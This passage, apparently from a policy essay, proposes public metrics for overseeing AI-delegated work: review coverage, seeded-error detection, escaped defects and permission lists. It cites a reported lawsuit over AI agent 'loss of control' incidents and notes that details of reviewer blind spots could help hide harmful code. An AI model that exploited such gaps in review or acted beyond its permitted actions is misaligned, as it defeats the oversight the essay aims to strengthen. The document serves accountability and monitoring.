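| Delegated work | All outputs that went into use, by type | Company records, with a stated rule for identifying AI work | Quarterly | Public |
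| Review coverage | Delegated outputs that went into use, by level of risk | Review records, with AI reviews and very fast approvals shown separately | Quarterly | Public |
| Time spent checking | Researchers' and engineers' working hours | Random days, reported only for large groups | Quarterly | Public |
| Errors that reviewers catch | Known errors placed in the review queue | Test run by people outside the reviewing team | Quarterly | Rate to the public, details to evaluators |
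| Escaped defects | Random sample of delegated outputs in use | Deep audit, with undecided cases shown separately | Every six months | Rate to the public, details to evaluators |
| Discovery lag | Defects found after release, by severity | Incident records, comparing work of the same age | Every six months | Public |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | All decisions on a list fixed in advance | Survey at each sign-off | Quarterly summary | Government |
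| Actions AI may take without approval | All actions on a list fixed in advance | Permission list, checked against a sample of logs | After each major change | Summary to the public, full list to evaluators |

Denominators matter because raw incident counts favour companies that run their agents less or search those runs less thoroughly. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Nobody can tell from that number whether OpenAI's agents are more dangerous than a competitor's without knowing how many runs each company had and how thoroughly it searched them.

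Companies could use different definitions if they publish enough detail for readers to adjust for the differences. Suppose one company reports 90% coverage and counts approvals that took less than a minute, while another reports 70% and excludes them. If the first company also reports that these approvals make up a third of its reviews, readers can work out that its comparable figure is 60%. For deep audits, an outside body could give both companies' auditors the same 50 outputs and compare the faults they report.

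Quarterly figures are worthwhile when the amount of work grows quickly. The invented team's output, for example, would grow eightfold between annual reports. Deep audits take more resources, so doing them every six months is a reasonable compromise. Some details should stay confidential even when the rate is public, because a list of the errors that reviewers usually miss could help someone hide harmful code.

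The work would take little of a large company's engineering time. At the rates assumed earlier, two rounds of 300 deep audits a year and 100 new seeded errors each quarter would take 2,800 hours a year, which is about 0.1% of the working time of 1,000 engineers but about 7% of the working time of 20. A legal duty could therefore exempt small firms, as the DSA does, or require from them only figures they can take from existing records.
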